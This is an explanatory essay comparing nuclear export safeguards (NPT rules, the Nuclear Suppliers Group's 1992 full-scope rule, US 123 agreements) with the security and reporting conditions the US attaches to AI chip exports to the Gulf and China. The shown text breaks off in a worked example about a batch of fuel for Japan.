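# Inspection and monitoring as the price of buying strategic technology: nuclear exports and AI chips

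## What suppliers ask for, and why they ask

A condition of supply is a term that the buyer of strategic technology must accept before the seller's government will authorise the sale. Most conditions concern what happens after delivery. For example, international inspectors may visit a power plant, a data centre may have to report who uses its machines, or a government may promise never to build a certain kind of factory. The seller seldom accepts the same scrutiny. Nuclear exporters have sold on terms like these for more than half a century, and in the 2020s the United States began to attach comparable terms to its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. The nuclear trade calls the seller the supplier and the buyer the recipient, and these words fit the chip trade well enough.

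### A reactor and a shipment of chips

In December 2009 the Korea Electric Power Corporation won a contract to build four reactors at Barakah, west of Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Their combined capacity is 5,600 megawatts, according to figures in Asia Business Daily's *UAE Approves Operation License for Barakah Nuclear Power Plant Unit 2*. The design is Korean, but some of the supply is American. The French company Framatome has agreed to make fuel for the plant at its factory in Richland, Washington, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply nuclear fuel to UAE's Barakah plant*. The United States attaches conditions to its nuclear exports, and the UAE accepted them in 2009 in a nuclear cooperation agreement, called a "123 agreement" after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that requires one.

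Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress, list what the Act normally demands of a recipient outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The recipient must accept:

- inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with no end date for inspection of the American goods;
- a ban on using the goods for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose;
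- a US right to approve or refuse what it does with them later, including resale, enrichment, reprocessing and the storage of plutonium or highly enriched uranium;
- a duty to keep the material physically secure;
- a US right to demand the goods back if it explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

The UAE went further. It had to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which widens the access of IAEA inspectors, before the United States would license any export, according to US government papers held by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The UAE also gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own soil. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Either can produce reactor fuel or the explosive material for a bomb. If the UAE reverses that decision, the United States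 may stop cooperating and require the return of what it supplied, Arms Control Today reported.

Sixteen years later, in November 2025, the US government authorised two Gulf companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and assigned the monitoring to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of AI chips. The statement does not list the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggests publishing them.

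The recipient has been more forthcoming than the supplier. G42 says it developed a closed computing environment under the guidance of both governments, with limits on physical and electronic access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and segregation of the regulated hardware. It also announced plans to verify each chip's location and to use cryptography to track how much computing its clusters do.

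A July 2026 rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, and after that if BIS renews the permission. The security conditions on earlier shipments do not apply to these purchases, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The UAE has therefore bought the two technologies on very different terms. Its nuclear obligations are in a public agreement whose main contents US law prescribes, while its chip obligations were in unpublished licence terms that the US government dropped for new sales within eight months.

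### Why suppliers do not simply sell or refuse

A power reactor produces plutonium in its fuel rods as it generates electricity. The same cluster of AI chips can run a bank's software or train a model for an army. The danger lies in how the buyer uses these goods, which an inspection at the port can't determine. Refusing to sell would remove that danger, but the supplier would lose the sale and any influence that comes with it. Conditions let the supplier sell and keep some control over how the goods are used.

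A supplier can refuse to ship the goods, but it has less control once they are on another state's territory, under that state's police and courts. From then on, it learns mostly what the recipient lets it learn. Suppliers fear diversion, in which the recipient, or someone it deals with, moves the goods to a user, place or purpose that the supplier never authorised.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which showed nuclear exporters how much they could miss. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a large part of the effort went into buying items with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, which the export guidelines of the day did not cover, and then making the necessary materials at home. Exporters wrote new guidelines for such items in 1992.

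Unlike a reactor, a chip can be diverted without being moved, because a customer in another country can rent a chip in Abu Dhabi over the network. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey of ways to monitor chips, argues that US chip controls assume, without ensuring, that officials can verify the user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. An export ban alone does not give officials these abilities, so suppliers try to secure them by contract through reporting duties and site controls.

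Suppliers have motives besides safety. The Commerce Department presented the Gulf approvals as a way to promote American dominance in AI, and Just Security cites reports that the department released chips only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Suppliers also compete with one another. An exporter that insists on inspection loses orders to a rival that does not, which is why nuclear exporters have tried to agree on common terms. Anyone judging these deals should consider each motive separately, because the danger of a bomb can justify keeping plutonium under inspection but not a demand for investment.

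### The nuclear rules in brief

The IAEA uses measures called safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material actually there, take measurements, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. Safeguards can expose a diversion, and the risk of exposure may deter one, but inspectors have no power to stop a state that has decided to cheat.

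The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which promises never to acquire such weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on its peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, although all of them have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to the agency. Much of the resentment of supply conditions comes from this division.

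Under Article III.2 of the treaty, each party promises not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not define that equipment, so between 1971 and 1974 fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna to draw up a list and agree how to apply it. The group became the Zangger Committee, and its list is called the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards (Zangger Committee 2005). Its members set three conditions for supplying non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. The recipient must not divert the material to explosives, must place the import under IAEA safeguards, and must not re-export it to another such state that refuses safeguards. The exporters wanted these rules "on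 a basis of fair commercial competition", so that no supplier could win orders by setting weaker conditions.

Recipients can point to Article IV of the NPT, which recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", in conformity with their promises not to spread or acquire weapons. It also commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Suppliers and recipients disagree about how far that entitles anyone to a particular sale. The 2009 US agreement with the UAE leaves the question formally open. The UAE agreed to limit how it exercises its rights under the NPT, but the presidential message on the agreement, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, mentions a clause preserving both countries' inalienable rights under the treaty.

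The type of safeguards determines how much inspectors see in a country that has, for example, one imported reactor and one it built itself.

- **Item-specific safeguards** cover the imported reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it makes. The home-built reactor stays closed.
- **Full-scope safeguards**, also called comprehensive safeguards, cover all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, so the inspectors go to both reactors.
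- **The Additional Protocol** gives the IAEA more information and wider access, including to places that the state has not declared. A workshop making parts for enrichment machines might hold no uranium at all and still be of great interest.

Article III.2 requires safeguards only on the export and what the recipient makes with it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary association of exporting states that now has 48 members, made full-scope safeguards its general requirement in 1992.

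### AI chips and the licences that govern them

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers need many of them, linked together, to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its output is good. They also need chips to run the finished model for users. Regulators focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are hard to control, being much easier to copy and harder to see. Ansari, summarizing earlier work, describes computing power as detectable, because large training runs need physical sites and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a government can withhold the best chips; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted.

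Whether an export from the United States needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The exporter, say Nvidia, applies to BIS, and BIS and other agencies review the application under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means that the answer will almost always be no. "Case-by-case" review means that it depends on the facts and on what the recipient will agree to. The rules also reach later resales between foreigners. (Reactors and their fuel go through a separate channel, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

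The fullest public example of chip terms covers sales to China, a rival of the supplier. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, allows case-by-case review of exports to China of chips in the Nvidia H200 class. In return, exporters must certify that the chips are not for military use, describe how the recipient secures its site and screens its customers, and name any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment before it leaves. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will not, without the bureau's permission, pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users. Some terms do not concern misuse, such as the rule that the computing power shipped to China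 may not exceed half of what American customers have received in the same product. The duties formally fall on the exporter, but in practice a Chinese customer that wants the chips must answer questions about its premises and clients.

BIS changed its licence requirements again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that BIS restored the requirements for several groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo. Citing the risk of diversion, it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many US-headquartered recipients. Worldwide, exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. A later change of use can also trigger the requirement.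 BIS also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme of tiered access that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

### What sets a condition of supply apart

States come under inspection for several reasons, and the reason affects whether anyone can complain about it. A treaty duty applies whether or not a state buys anything. The UAE, as a non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT, would have to accept full-scope safeguards even if it had never ordered a reactor. The NPT does not require an Additional Protocol, so the United States' insistence on one before licensing exports was a condition of supply. For a state outside the treaty, such as Pakistan, even ordinary safeguards are a condition of importing.

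A sanction withholds goods to punish a state or change its conduct, while a condition of supply offers them to a state that agrees to terms, but the line between the two is not sharp. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licenses to export H200-class chips to China, which was close to an embargo. It then replaced that presumption with a list of conditions, but a customer who cannot meet them still faces something like the old embargo.

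The UN Security Council imposed weapons inspectors on Iraq as a term of the 1991 ceasefire, not as a condition of a purchase. Mutual inspection also differs from inspection tied to a purchase, where only the buyer is inspected. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases.

Conditions of supply themselves range from trivial to severe. Three questions help to place any one of them.

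Inspection and monitoring may cover a single load of fuel, every nuclear site in the country, or, where a state renounces enrichment, things the supplier never sold. Coverage often extends to what the recipient makes with the goods. American nuclear law applies to plutonium produced from American fuel, and the H200 rule applies to model weights produced with American chips.

Monitoring arrangements differ in who does the checking. IAEA inspectors work for an international agency that the recipient may belong to. The BIS export control officer in the UAE works for the supplier's government, as do the officials who make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and are being used as the recipient declared. G42's monitoring logs come from the recipient. There is little reason to trust all of these equally, and recipients find some more intrusive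 than others.

A supplier with the right to demand its goods back after a breach would struggle to ship home a reactor that has run for years. The threat of withholding future fuel and parts is probably more credible. The chip rules also rely on the threat of cutting off future supply. BIS has given data centres that already sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The consequences of breaching the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are less clear, because the group has no formal mechanism to enforce them, even against its own members.

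Recipients have accepted much of this. The Biden administration assumed that they would put up with procedural hurdles to get superior technology, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, and the UAE did. UAE USA United's *UAE-US Partnership for Secure Nuclear Energy* reports that the country's reactors now meet a quarter of its electricity needs. Nobody forced the UAE to order them, but the supplier wrote most of the terms and is not subject to them, and in the nuclear case the recipient can cite a treaty right to the technology. Whether a recipient is accepting fair conditions on dangerous goods or giving in to coercion depends largely on what it could have bought elsewhere and what it was already owed.

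## Conditions that cover a country's whole nuclear programme

Before 1992, a country outside the NPT could buy a reactor from some suppliers by opening only that reactor to inspectors. In April 1992, 27 exporting governments agreed to sell only to countries that put all their peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, including plants built without foreign help. They had argued about this rule on and off since India's nuclear test in 1974. For much of that time, the main obstacle was France, itself a supplier, and its objections were similar to those recipients still make.

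### One imported reactor and one built at home

Suppose a country outside the NPT has two reactors. It bought one abroad, along with the fuel. Its own engineers designed and built the other, which runs on uranium from the country's own mines.

Under item-specific safeguards, IAEA inspectors follow the imported reactor's fuel from delivery onwards. They count the fuel assemblies, check their locations against the records, and track the plutonium that forms inside them, even after the used fuel leaves the site. If the country uses this plutonium in a bomb, the inspectors have a fair chance of noticing. The home-built reactor also makes plutonium, but the inspectors never see it. The country could use that plutonium in a bomb without breaking its safeguards agreement, because nothing it imported would have gone into the bomb.

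The supplier would still have helped with the home-built reactor. Foreign fuel for the imported reactor leaves more of the country's own uranium for the home-built one, and engineers who trained at the imported reactor can go on to work at the other. Inspectors who count fuel assemblies at the imported reactor can't detect either kind of help, which is the main argument for conditions that cover the whole programme.

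Under full-scope safeguards, inspectors visit both the imported reactor and the home-built one, as well as any plant that makes or reprocesses fuel. A fuel assembly missing from the home-built reactor counts against the country as much as one missing from the import. The inspectors can also report that everything the country has declared, rather than just the import, has stayed in peaceful use.

Under such a condition, the supplier of one reactor also secures the inspection of others that it did not design, sell or fuel. The NPT already requires this of its non-nuclear-weapon members, so the condition mainly affects the few states that stayed out of the treaty, above all India, Pakistan and Israel. To buy from the supplier, they must accept inspections that they declined to accept by treaty.

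### The London talks

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. A reactor supplied by Canada had helped to produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water that this type of reactor needs to run. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history drawn from British archives, notes that the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed. Item-specific safeguards on the reactor would have covered the plutonium, so the test was a good argument for inspecting every import but only an indirect one for inspecting the rest of a country's nuclear programme.

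Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that June that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). In August he decided to bring the main exporters together. His advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the smaller meeting. Seven governments met in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Outsiders called them the London Club, and they later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

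The Americans thought French participation essential. France was a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. France agreed to come only if the group kept its meetings confidential, left existing contracts alone and decided by consensus, which would let France block any rule it disliked. Kissinger gave these assurances in writing.

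Canada, whose reactor India had used, soon pressed for safeguards on a recipient's whole programme, and its term for these, "full-scope" safeguards, caught on. Stewart reports that by the summer of 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven supported the idea and that two more would accept it if France did.

### Why France refused

French officials told the Americans that full-scope safeguards were "alien" to their philosophy, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Embassy London telegram 14177 to State Department* (1975). They saw the rule as a way of imposing the NPT's obligations through trade. France had refused to sign the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory, so it could hardly make other holdouts accept the treaty's inspections as a condition of sale.

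They also worried about how the group looked. According to the National Security Archive, they said in bilateral talks that they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and being accused of ganging up on states outside the treaty. They did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the arrangement through which Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and each ally could veto another's sales. They were willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier could win orders by asking less of buyers.

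It is hard to say how far commerce lay behind these principles. American officials had intelligence in October 1974 that France was signing new nuclear export contracts, probably with Pakistan and South Korea. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993), the Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, blames commercial interest for the unwillingness of some suppliers, which he does not name, to go beyond the 1977 terms. The French papers that might settle the matter are closed indefinitely. However, France agreed under American pressure to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and told Pakistan so in March 1977, while still refusing full-scope safeguards. A government that cared only about sales might be expected to protect that contract first, although a general rule would have put many more contracts at risk.

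In August 1975 the British explored a way round the refusal, a scheme called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. If the country with two reactors sent used fuel from the imported one to a reprocessing plant it had built itself, item-specific safeguards would follow the fuel and the plutonium extracted from it. The British scheme would also cover the plant, so inspectors could see whatever else the country processed there.

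A country could avoid this by keeping its two fuel supplies strictly apart, with a separate reprocessing plant for the home-built reactor. But some countries could not afford two plants, and for them contamination would have come fairly close to full-scope safeguards, without any mention of the NPT.

The scheme was partly a bargaining device. According to an official letter of that month, which Stewart quotes, there was "very little hope" of persuading the French to accept full-scope safeguards, but they would probably find contamination almost as unattractive. They might then accept a compromise in which only the sale of sensitive equipment and technology would trigger inspection of the whole fuel cycle.

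In September France proposed its own contamination principle, which it called the traditional interpretation. Safeguards would apply to any material produced in an exported facility. France argued that this would achieve "the practical equivalent" of what Canada wanted. In the case of the two reactors it would not, because the country could still keep inspectors out of the home-built reactor, which runs on home-mined uranium. Kissinger did not want to lose France over the point, so he did not back Canada, and Canada gave way. A British compromise that autumn satisfied nobody. France conceded only that the group might consider full-scope safeguards again in future.

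### Guidelines without the rule

The seven agreed on guidelines in November 1975 and then brought in eight European governments from both sides of the Cold War. All fifteen sent the text to the IAEA in January 1978. The item-specific rule is in paragraph 4 of the text, printed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), under which suppliers should transfer items on the trigger list "only when covered by IAEA safeguards".

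For the most sensitive technology, the guidelines went a little further. A country that bought an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period, on the assumption that it had learned from the import. This extended safeguards to plants the supplier had not sold, but still left out much of the country's nuclear programme, including any reactor it built itself.

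Several governments said in their covering letters that they wanted stricter conditions than the guidelines set. Poland and Czechoslovakia announced that they would supply a non-nuclear-weapon state only if all its nuclear activity was under safeguards. East Germany promised to keep arguing for the same principle, and the Soviet Union called it "a necessary condition" for effective safeguards. Italy, which was a customer as well as a supplier, insisted that nothing in the guidelines could limit its own rights under Article IV of the NPT, the article that recipients cite.

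By then, the decade's last attempt to require full-scope safeguards had already failed. President Carter's administration, which took office in January 1977, reversed Kissinger's approach and lobbied for them, but France and West Germany remained opposed. According to the Wilson Center's *State Department telegram 222114 to U.S. Embassy Paris* (1977), the French talked of withdrawing, or of opposing further meetings, because they said the group had "fully achieved" its objectives. The Americans persuaded them to stay, then turned to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that this had postponed the question indefinitely. After September 1977 the full group did not meet again for more than thirteen years.

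The end of the group's meetings also hindered export controls that had little to do with full-scope safeguards. By 1976 the British suspected that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters. These electrical devices have many industrial uses, and some types can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The guidelines did not cover them. The British had no meeting at which to raise the matter, so they imposed their own control in 1978 and approached other manufacturing countries one by one. Stewart thinks the group would probably have dealt with these purchases if it had kept meeting, even without agreement on full-scope safeguards. Nobody can test that, but the slow and patchy controls that followed make it plausible.

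Meanwhile, governments adopted the full-scope rule separately. According to Strulak, Canada did so in 1976, Australia and Sweden in 1977, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the United States (through a law discussed in the next section) in 1978, Japan in 1989 and Germany in 1990. Until the other suppliers did the same, a buyer that one supplier turned away could try another.

### Iraq and the French change of mind

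In 1990 a committee of the conference that reviews the NPT every five years recommended that suppliers require full-scope safeguards for nuclear exports. The Gulf War and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme prompted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to meet again, at The Hague in March 1991.

Iraq is an odd argument for full-scope safeguards, because the NPT already obliged it to accept them. Controls on industrial equipment and wider access for inspectors are the remedies that fit its case. In its press statement after the April 1992 Warsaw meeting, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) led with a new control list of some 65 industrial items as the response to purchases like Iraq's, and separately described the full-scope rule as "a further major outcome".

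Iraq made governments willing to settle long-standing issues. By March 1991 France had told its partners that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards and was reconsidering the NPT. It announced its decision to join that year and acceded in August 1992. In Stewart's account, France joined because staying outside the treaty made less sense after the Cold War and damaged its credibility on disarmament at a time when it wanted to launch its own initiatives. Joining also removed the principle on which France had refused in 1975.

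In October 1991 the United Kingdom, France, Belgium and the Netherlands told a working group that they had adopted the full-scope policy, according to a British file catalogued as *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023). Italy said it would follow. Germany, with Australian support, proposed adding the requirement to the common guidelines.

### The Warsaw statement, clause by clause

The statement of 3 April 1992 is little more than a page long. The IAEA circulated it in May as INFCIRC/405, and the text below follows the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992).

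Under clause (a), suppliers should not authorise the transfer of anything on the trigger list to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has an agreement with the IAEA that puts under safeguards all the "source and special fissionable material" in its "current and future" peaceful nuclear work. Source material is essentially natural uranium and thorium, while special fissionable material includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The recipient must have "brought into force" the agreement, so a signature or a promise is not enough. Because the agreement must also cover future work, a country cannot qualify by accepting safeguards at its existing plants and then refuse them at new ones.

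The clause covers technology and components as well as whole reactors, and it sets no minimum size. The press statement issued the same day used the looser phrase "significant, new nuclear exports".

Clause (b) allows a supplier to sell to a state without full-scope safeguards "in exceptional cases", when it deems the transfer essential for the safe operation of an existing facility that is itself under safeguards. The reasoning is easy to follow, since withholding a part that a running reactor needs does not make anyone safer. However, the clause does not define "essential", and it leaves that judgement to the government that wants to make the sale. Suppliers need only inform one another of such transfers and consult "if appropriate".

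Clause (c) exempts existing agreements and contracts, much as France had demanded for its own contracts in 1975. The adherents "underline the importance" of bringing all supplies into line, but they set no deadline.

Clause (d) lets each supplier impose additional conditions as national policy. Full-scope safeguards are therefore a minimum, and a supplier may ask a recipient for more. American demands on the UAE, for example, went well beyond that minimum.

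The adherents ended with an appeal to all other exporting states to adopt the policy.

In a report that Stewart quotes, British officials judged the resulting common standard "reasonably high". They noted that most members had announced some version of the policy before the Warsaw meeting, but that the terms had varied and implementation had been patchy.

A year later, at Lucerne in Switzerland, the group put the rule into its guidelines. The amended paragraph 4, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications reçues de certains Etats Membres concernant les directives applicables à l'exportation* (1993), repeats the Warsaw clauses but tightens the exemption for old contracts. That exemption now applied to agreements drawn up on or before 3 April 1992. Exports under them still needed item-specific safeguards, and suppliers agreed to try to have the full-scope rule applied as soon as possible. Russia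 and Germany disagreed over whether to set an end date for the old arrangements. They settled on "best endeavours", according to the archive's summary of *Pages 198-201 from FCO 177-1349*.

Under a sentence also added at Lucerne, the rule would apply to a government that joined after April 1992 only for agreements it made after joining. This was probably hard to avoid, since new members would not have joined on worse terms than the old ones. It also allowed a supplier outside the group to sign a broad agreement with a customer, join, and keep selling under it.

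The group has since tightened its conditions. In 1994 it adopted the principle that an exporter must also be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, so full-scope safeguards were still necessary but no longer sufficient. In 2011 it made the Additional Protocol, or a regional equivalent, a condition of enrichment and reprocessing exports. These guidelines appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011).

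### Sales that strained the rule

The difficult sales have mostly concerned India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, remain outside the NPT and do not accept full-scope safeguards. Stewart notes that other members of the group were already worried in 1994 that Russia was not keeping its commitment, because it was supplying India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant. Russia defended the power plant by saying that the Soviet Union had agreed to build it in 1988, so the exemption for existing agreements covered it. In 2001, Russia invoked the safety exception instead to supply fuel to India's Tarapur power station, and delivered it even though most of the group objected.

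China joined the group in 2004, when it was already building reactors in Pakistan. It later agreed to build more and said that an earlier agreement between the two countries covered them. The United States and others disputed this. China could cite the sentence about latecomers in its defence, but it is a stretch to read that sentence as permission for reactors that nobody had ordered when China joined. As with Russia, the government making the sale decided whether the sale qualified, and the group could not overrule it.

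In 2008 the group itself made the largest exception. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, to accept safeguards on the civilian ones and an Additional Protocol, and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, the members allowed exports to its safeguarded civilian plants. India gained access to the market while keeping some of its reactors closed to inspectors, which the 1992 rule had been written to prevent.

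Even so, the rule has had some effect. The group says, in an account of itself reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), that almost all its members' refusals of export licences have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. It gives no figures and is not a neutral source, but the disputed sales also suggest that the rule mattered. Russia and China looked for exemptions to cite, and India's supporters spent three years obtaining a formal one. These efforts would have been unnecessary if suppliers had felt free to ignore the rule.

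### Who made the rule, and for whom

The 27 governments at Warsaw were those of 23 European states, including Russia, and of the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. No state from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East took part. The guidelines are a common policy that each government applies through its own export legislation. They are not legally binding and formally commit only the governments that adopted them, but in practice the burden fell on states that were absent.

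Most of the 27 states that made the rule were asking others to accept a condition they had already accepted themselves. Twenty-three had no nuclear weapons and were already under full-scope safeguards through the NPT, and many of these were large importers of nuclear goods. The other four, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France, had nuclear weapons and had not accepted the same condition. Britain's aims for the guidelines in 1975 included leaving its status as a nuclear-weapon state unaffected and sparing its nuclear industry unnecessary burdens. The guidelines of that period applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states.

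The suppliers knew early on that they looked like a cartel, and some of the group's unusual features come from trying to avoid that impression. It has no founding treaty or secretariat. In 1978 its members sent the IAEA fifteen sets of letters, many with identical wording, as if each had reached its decision alone. France insisted that the guidelines apply to both parties and non-parties to the NPT, so that nobody could call them discriminatory. According to the National Security Archive, the US State Department was reluctant to publish guidelines that lacked full-scope safeguards, but agreed because secrecy was encouraging talk in the developing world of a "secret cartel".

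In the 1970s the group also discussed inviting developing importers to join, with India and Pakistan as possible candidates, but decided nothing. Russia raised the idea of including India again in 1991. The group eventually offered outsiders information through press statements from 1991, public seminars from 1997 and a website in 2002.

The complaint has continued despite this. A speaker at the IAEA's General Conference in 1993 objected that suppliers had undermined Article IV by widening their restrictions. In its 2026 account, the group acknowledges that outsiders resent requirements "made without their participation". It replies that it does not limit supply or decide on licences collectively, and that its aim has always been to keep trade from spreading weapons.

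That reply is fair but incomplete. A commercial cartel restricts output or fixes prices to raise its members' profits, and there is little sign that the full-scope rule did either. But the governments of 1978 also wrote that they wanted to take safeguards out of "the field of commercial competition". Once the main exporters ask for the same inspections, a buyer can still shop around on price and design but has few places left to look for an easier inspection regime.

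The better answer to the charge is that states outside the group endorsed the rule. The review committee had recommended it in 1990, before the Warsaw meeting, and in 1995 the members of the NPT, most of them recipients, endorsed it as a condition of new supply. Their approval carries more weight than the suppliers' own assurances, though less with the states the rule was aimed at, which were outside the treaty and had no vote. India and Pakistan have since applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports, and the group has turned them down each time because they are not parties to the NPT.

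## Rights that stay attached to the goods: US nuclear cooperation agreements

The 1992 rule governs who may buy nuclear goods. American law has required full-scope safeguards since 1978, and it also gives the United States a say over what the buyer later does with the goods and any plutonium it makes from them. A country accepts these terms by signing a 123 agreement. The United States has 26 of these agreements, covering 50 countries, according to a former head of the State Department bureau that negotiates them, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

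An American company can't export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel unless a 123 agreement is in force, but the agreement doesn't oblige anyone to sell. GAO (1988), the audit office of the US Congress, quotes a 1977 Senate report saying that the agreements set the terms on which the United States may later commit itself to supply. Some nuclear business doesn't need an agreement. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the secretary of energy can authorise a company to share reactor designs or train foreign operators, and the Commerce Department licenses industrial goods that also have nuclear uses.

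### The nine criteria

Section 123 dates from 1954, but its strictest conditions come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. Before that, an agreement could specify which transfers abroad the recipient was free to make. The 1978 Act dropped that provision and required new partners to guarantee that they would not transfer or reprocess American material without US approval. It also let Congress review export licences under both existing and new agreements, and provided for a halt to exports if a country tested a nuclear device or violated its safeguards agreement.

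The full list of nine criteria is in U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of federal law that contains Section 123.

Two of them concern safeguards. The recipient must keep safeguards on the American goods, and on any plutonium or enriched uranium it uses in them or makes with them, for as long as it holds them, even if the agreement ends. The statute also requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept full-scope safeguards, but only as a condition of "continued United States nuclear supply". A recipient that wanted nothing more from the United States would therefore still owe the first duty.

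Another criterion bans any use in nuclear explosives, in research on them, or for "any other military purpose". The United States and Euratom, the nuclear community of the European Union's members, agreed in their 1995 *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* that the last phrase does not cover supplying a military base with power from an ordinary grid, or making medical isotopes in a reactor for a military hospital. The ban also applies to China, a nuclear-weapon state. The former official writing in The Foreign Service Journal reports that China adapted Western reactor-design software for its navy's propulsion programme.

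Three criteria give the United States consent rights. The recipient must get US consent before it passes the goods, or material made with them, to another country or an unauthorised person. It must also get consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material, or changes the form of plutonium, used fuel or highly enriched uranium (above 20 percent uranium-235). It may store plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places the United States has approved in advance.

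Two more requirements cover physical security and the right to demand the goods back. The right of return also covers plutonium made from the goods, but the statute does not require that right in agreements with nuclear-weapon states.

The last criterion covers sensitive technology, such as unpublished designs for an enrichment plant. If the United States transfers such technology, all the other requirements extend to any plant the recipient builds with it and to the material that plant produces.

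### One batch of fuel

Suppose an American factory makes a batch of low-enriched uranium fuel for a Japanese power company. *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, which the two governments signed in November 1987, governs the fuel. The agreement bars transfers of sensitive technology, so the criterion on know-how does not apply. Japan also holds some long-term consents, which the steps below leave out for the moment.

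Before the fuel leaves, the US government notifies Japan in writing. Japan confirms in writing that it will hold the fuel under the agreement and that the company is authorised to receive it. Without this notice, the fuel would not come under the agreement.

Once the fuel arrives, the company can load it into a reactor or sell it to another authorised Japanese company without asking the US government. Japan could also enrich the uranium further, as long as it stayed below 20 percent, because the agreement already approves this.

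Some of the uranium turns into plutonium in the reactor, and American rights cover that plutonium too. This makes little difference to the company for now. It can leave the used fuel in its cooling pond indefinitely, because the rule on plutonium stores does not apply to plutonium still inside used fuel.

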